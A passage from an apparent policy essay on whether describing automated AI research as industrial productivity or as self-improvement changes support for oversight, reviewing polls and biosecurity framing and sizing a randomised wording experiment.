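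If the result is right, industrial language could attract more public attention than its critics expect. An announcement that AI now does most of an engineer's coding describes the work in terms of productivity, but it could also make other workers wonder about their own jobs. But they would probably push for protection against unemployment, and a law requiring retraining for engineers would not help keep a lab's agents under control.

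### What polls add

Polls in 2026 found broad support for controlling AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll in which about eight in ten also wanted AI to stay under human control. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar bill against superintelligence.

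Organisations that work on AI policy have found similar majorities. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development.

A poll that asks everyone the same question about superintelligence or human control can't show whether they would have answered differently if the question had been about engineering productivity. Comparing two polls doesn't solve the problem, because polls that describe AI differently usually also differ in date, sample and the policy proposed.

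The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of wording. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, a week after Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement and before the Hugging Face break-in. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards rather than no regulation. The institute concludes that support holds up when the framing changes.

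But the eight questions also proposed different policies. A voter could reasonably want mandatory safety standards without wanting security agencies to test models, so the 19-point range mixes the effect of wording with real differences in what voters want. Another pair of questions kept the wording of one policy the same and changed the alternative. Support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when it was data centres with guardrails. Voters were comparing the options offered, and the two questions did not differ in how they described the AI itself.

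Some experiments on regulation have a similar limit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at two Swedish universities, varied the features of possible regulations to find out which ones people preferred. All participants read the same introduction, which defined AI as allowing machines to do things that usually need human intelligence. This design can show what kind of regulation people want, but not whether describing AI differently would change their minds.

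The polls count against the version of the escape hypothesis in which industrial language has persuaded the public that AI needs no oversight, since large majorities favour oversight. Stronger language would also have few opponents to convert. In the June poll, only 6 per cent of voters disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Stronger language could still make supporters care more, since agreeing with a pollster takes little effort and most voters have other priorities.

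### Milder words that are meant to increase compliance

Jo Husbands of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences has argued, in the context of dual-use research in biology (work that others could misuse), that milder language can make people take a danger more seriously. *Responsibilities or Requirements* (Husbands, 2014) explains that security officials and diplomats naturally begin with legal requirements for scientists. Husbands prefers to begin with the responsibilities of a good scientist and to treat security as one part of responsible science, alongside matters such as research integrity.

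In the slides *Framing Biosecurity as Part of Responsible Science*, Husbands gives several reasons for this framing. Biologists already have traditions of governing themselves and working safely, so the idea is familiar to them. It can reach scientists in industry and public health who have never thought of their work as related to weapons. It also treats scientists as people who can help solve the problem, while a security frame can make them feel like suspects. She doesn't want to replace the law. Courses on responsible science can still teach the Biological Weapons Convention, and specialists who work with dangerous pathogens still need detailed security training.

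Her evidence is mostly experience from more than ten years of work by the academy and its partners, along with signs that institutions have accepted the idea. In 2013, for example, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on the value of "using science responsibly" as a theme for reaching scientists in different fields. This shows that diplomats liked the phrase, but not that scientists who heard it reported risky experiments more often or followed safety rules more closely than scientists who heard about legal duties.

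A Swiss project offers some independent support. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions with more than 40 representatives of most of the country's academic life-science institutions. The participants found a formal code of conduct too restrictive but welcomed efforts to raise awareness and educate scientists, so the organisers produced a brochure. However, the participants may have preferred this approach because it required less of scientists than a code would, rather than because the language was friendlier. Most of the Swiss scientists interviewed after the bird flu controversy supported some form of regulation, though few had thought about misuse in relation to their own work.

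The same approach might work inside an AI lab. An engineer who thinks runaway AI is science fiction may ignore a warning about it but readily agree that a good engineer logs what the agents do and checks their changes. Industrial language would then increase compliance, as Dean Ball suggested when he argued for handling the problem with familiar tools. It would work less well for deciding whether research should go ahead, because a professional norm of careful checking doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a project.

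### Testing the two descriptions directly

None of these experiments compares an industrial description of automated AI research with a description of the same work as self-improvement. A direct test would need two short texts that give the same facts, for example that a company's agents write 80 per cent of the code for its next model and run most of the tests, and that engineers approve the final version. One text would call the agents "an engineering productivity platform", and the other would call them "a system that is building its successor". A third text could add a sentence about loss of control, to separate the effect of the label from that of the warning that often accompanies it.

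Researchers would assign the texts at random and ask participants whether the government should require an independent audit of the company. To test Baumgartner and Jones's idea, they could also ask how important the issue is and which committee or agency should handle it. Another group could read both descriptions, since that is closer to real debate. For the self-assessment route, the participants should be model evaluators. They could see the same test results under either description and judge whether the agents amount to a mid-career research assistant, the comparison in OpenAI's threshold.

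The main practical difficulty is the number of people. Suppose about half of the participants would support an audit, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and want 80 per cent power, which means that if the difference is real, they would find it in four out of five such experiments. The number needed in each group is roughly

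n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share who support an audit (0.5) and d is the difference (0.05). The figure of 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. The answer is about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 for two groups. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

Experiments on the public can easily be this large. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), for example, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on the politics of AI. There are far fewer officials to survey. Congress has 535 voting members, so if each had two aides who worked on technology, there would be 1,070 such aides. Even if all of them replied, that would be about a third of the number needed. The table uses the same formula, with assumed reply rates, to estimate the smallest difference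 that various samples could reliably detect.

| Participants | Number replying | Number in each of two groups | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, in a survey as large as that of Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 | 5,709 | About 3 points |
| Congressional technology aides, if all reply | 1,070 | 535 | About 9 points |
| State legislators, if one in ten of about 7,400 replies | 740 | 370 | About 10 points |
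| Congressional technology aides, if one in ten replies | 107 | 53 or 54 | About 27 points |

An experiment with 107 aides would usually miss a 10-point wording effect, although an effect that size could decide a close committee vote. The aides who replied might also be unusually interested in AI. Many would already have heard about RSI from OpenAI or Anthropic, so finding no difference might mean only that the experiment came too late to affect their views.

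Researchers could get more information from each official by asking for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and by having each official judge several fictional companies, with the description chosen at random each time. But an experienced aide might notice that the wording kept changing and guess the purpose of the study.

Randomised studies of specialists are possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. The texts differed in author and argument as well as vocabulary, so wording alone could not explain a difference in the experts' reactions. Using texts that present identical facts in different words would avoid that problem, but such a study would be hard to run on the people inside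 labs who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. There are probably even fewer of them than the aides in Congress, and their employers would have to let them take part.
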